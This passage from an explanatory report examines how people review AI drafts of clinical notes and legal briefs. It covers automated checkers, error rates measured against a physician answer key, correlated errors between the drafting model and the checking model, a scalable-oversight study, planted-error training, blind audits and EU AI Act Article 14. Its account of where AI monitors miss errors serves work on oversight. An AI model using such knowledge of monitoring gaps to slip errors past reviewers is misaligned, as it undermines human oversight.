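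Physician review of 100 drafts provided the answer key:

| | Basic checker | Enhanced checker | Physician review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts with at least one error | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| Drafts with a clinical reasoning error | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Drafts with a communication error | 37 | 32 | 16 |
| Drafts given exactly the same codes as by the physician | 33 | 50 | – |
| Share of the physician's error codes found | 29% | 58% | – |
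| Share of the checker's codes that the physician agreed with | 23% | 44% | – |

The enhanced checker flagged fewer drafts than the basic one but agreed with the physician more often, so the number of flags is a poor measure of how well a checker works. The enhanced version still passed at least 21 of the 57 drafts in which the physician found an error, because it flagged only 36 drafts in total. More than half of the error codes it assigned did not match the physician's. A clinician using it would have spent time on many false alarms and could not have treated an unflagged draft as safe.

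Half of the 100 drafts were ones the automated system had flagged, so 57% is not an estimate of how often ordinary drafts contain errors. The answer key also depends on one physician's reading of each draft. Some disagreements with the key may reflect different standards, particularly over whether an instruction was ambiguous. Others arose because the checkers often missed violations of local workflow rules, some of which staff had never written down.

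Chen and colleagues also ran the enhanced checker on 1,570 drafts and compared those that clinicians had used with those they had discarded. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, which suggests that clinicians reject many of the worst drafts. Some omissions, including missed needs for urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts, but the differences were about one percentage point or less. Because there were only 132 used drafts, one or two drafts could account for each difference.

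The study compared checkers with physicians but did not show clinicians the flags as they reviewed drafts, so it did not test whether the checker would have improved their work.

### Why shared errors make a checker less useful

A checker adds little if it gets the same facts wrong as the model that wrote the draft. Suppose a drafting model gets 50 of 1,000 facts wrong, and a checker that works out each fact for itself and flags every disagreement also gets 50 wrong. If both make the same 50 errors, the checker flags none of them.

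If the two models' errors are independent, the checker gets about 5% of the drafter's 50 errors wrong too:

50 × 0.05 = 2.5 errors unflagged

If the checker instead gets 80% of those same facts wrong, and repeats the drafter's answer each time, it misses many more:

50 × 0.80 = 40 errors unflagged

Both checkers are 95% accurate on the full set, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish them. A developer has to test the checker on the drafter's errors. Using the same model to draft and check makes shared errors more likely, and models from different developers may also share errors if they learned from similar text.

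Suppose reviewers correct every flagged error and catch 40% of the rest. On average, 1.5 errors remain with the independent checker, 24 with the correlated checker, and 30 with no checker. If a clean report makes reviewers less careful and they catch fewer than 25% of the unflagged errors, the correlated checker leaves more errors than using no checker.

Roughly half of the independent checker's flags are false alarms, because it gets about 47 facts wrong that the drafter got right. If reviewers get used to dismissing flags, they may dismiss some correct ones too.

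A panel of models can help reviewers by exposing a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that they all make. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* used such a panel to identify which facts in summaries of cancer research readers should check against the original.

Looking up a cited case in a legal database is a more independent check than AI review, because the result does not depend on what a language model has learned. A lookup would probably have caught the invented cases in *Flycatcher*, where the lawyer said he had relied on AI review.

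### How machine help can mislead the reviewer

Scalable oversight researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that may know more than they do, often with help from AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could help people check its own answers. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes.

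Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but it did not help. Their answers were correct 73% of the time, compared with 74% for participants without a list. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave, participants with a list did significantly worse, but the difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer.

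After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in a conclusion whenever they confirmed a claim that supported it. A lawyer could make the same mistake by confirming that three cited cases exist and then trusting what the brief says about them. A machine critique could make this worse if it directs attention to claims that are easy to confirm, although the experiment did not test that explanation directly.

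In another experiment, 192 people discussed questions with a model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. These participants were more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well. The comparison for wrong answers was exploratory and needs repeating. Still, asking a model for the best case against a draft may be safer than asking whether the draft is correct.

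### Planted errors with feedback

Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, much as reviewers of good drafts rarely see errors. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag and then tells the screener about it. Screeners therefore see more threats and get regular feedback. At many airports, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

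Planted targets can improve the search for real ones. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. They found 75.6% of the real targets when the researchers planted extra ones, compared with 68.0% without them. Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at shapes resembling whichever letter was planted more often, but did not inspect more shapes overall. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, rather than from feedback alone.

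When all the planted targets were the same letter, the benefit did not extend to the other letter. A law firm that planted only invented cases might similarly train lawyers to search for case names without improving their checks of what real cases decided. The firm would also need to plant misquotations and reversed holdings, and leave out some authorities.

Planted items can also be unrealistic. Airport screeners in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues judged that 34% of the planted images had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying in plain sight. If screeners learn to spot such flaws, their scores may overstate how well they find real weapons. A clumsy false sentence planted in a fluent medical note would have the same effect on reviewers' scores.

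Planting errors in live records would also require software that restores the correct text before anyone else uses the note, even if the reviewer missed the error. Using practice documents avoids the risk of leaving a planted error in a real record.

### Random audits without the draft

An auditor who has not seen the draft can start from the evidence without anchoring on the machine's version. For a visit note, the auditor listens to the recording and lists the important facts before opening the signed note. For a brief, the auditor first researches the legal question and reads the cited cases. The auditor then compares the draft and the signed version with that evidence.

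Auditing documents against recordings is one of the few ways to find omissions in live work, but it is slow. It also requires hospitals to keep some recordings, which conflicts with deleting them quickly for privacy. Auditors also miss errors, as the annotators in Zhou's study did.

Small audits give uncertain results. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, an audit of 200 notes will cover about ten such drafts. If reviewers corrected the errors in five of them, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from roughly 19% to 81%. A hospital could not use such an imprecise estimate to rank individual doctors, but it could combine audits across departments and over several years. It should include some of the same old documents in each audit to check whether the auditors' own standards have changed.

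Audits might also make reviewers more careful by raising the chance that someone finds a missed error. In the earlier example of the salaried reviewer, careful checking broke even when that chance rose from 5% to 25%. Auditing 21% of documents would raise it that much if auditors found every error in them, and checking would then break even if each discovered error still cost the reviewer $10,000. Few employers would audit that many documents or impose such a large penalty, so small audits are more useful for measuring review than for deterring carelessness.

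### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias".

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

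Many drafting tools may fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that help courts research and interpret facts and law, but not a private lawyer's drafting tool. Whether an ambient scribe counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it qualifies as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

A duty to help people stay aware of automation bias probably does little by itself to change their behaviour. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when a model gave them flawed advice, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent the bias. Awareness could still help if it leads a hospital to give reviewers more time or leads a reviewer to open the source.

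For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. For most other systems, the article leaves the choice of safeguards open. A provider might try to comply with little more than a warning in the manual, but regulators could reasonably ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors when they use the system.
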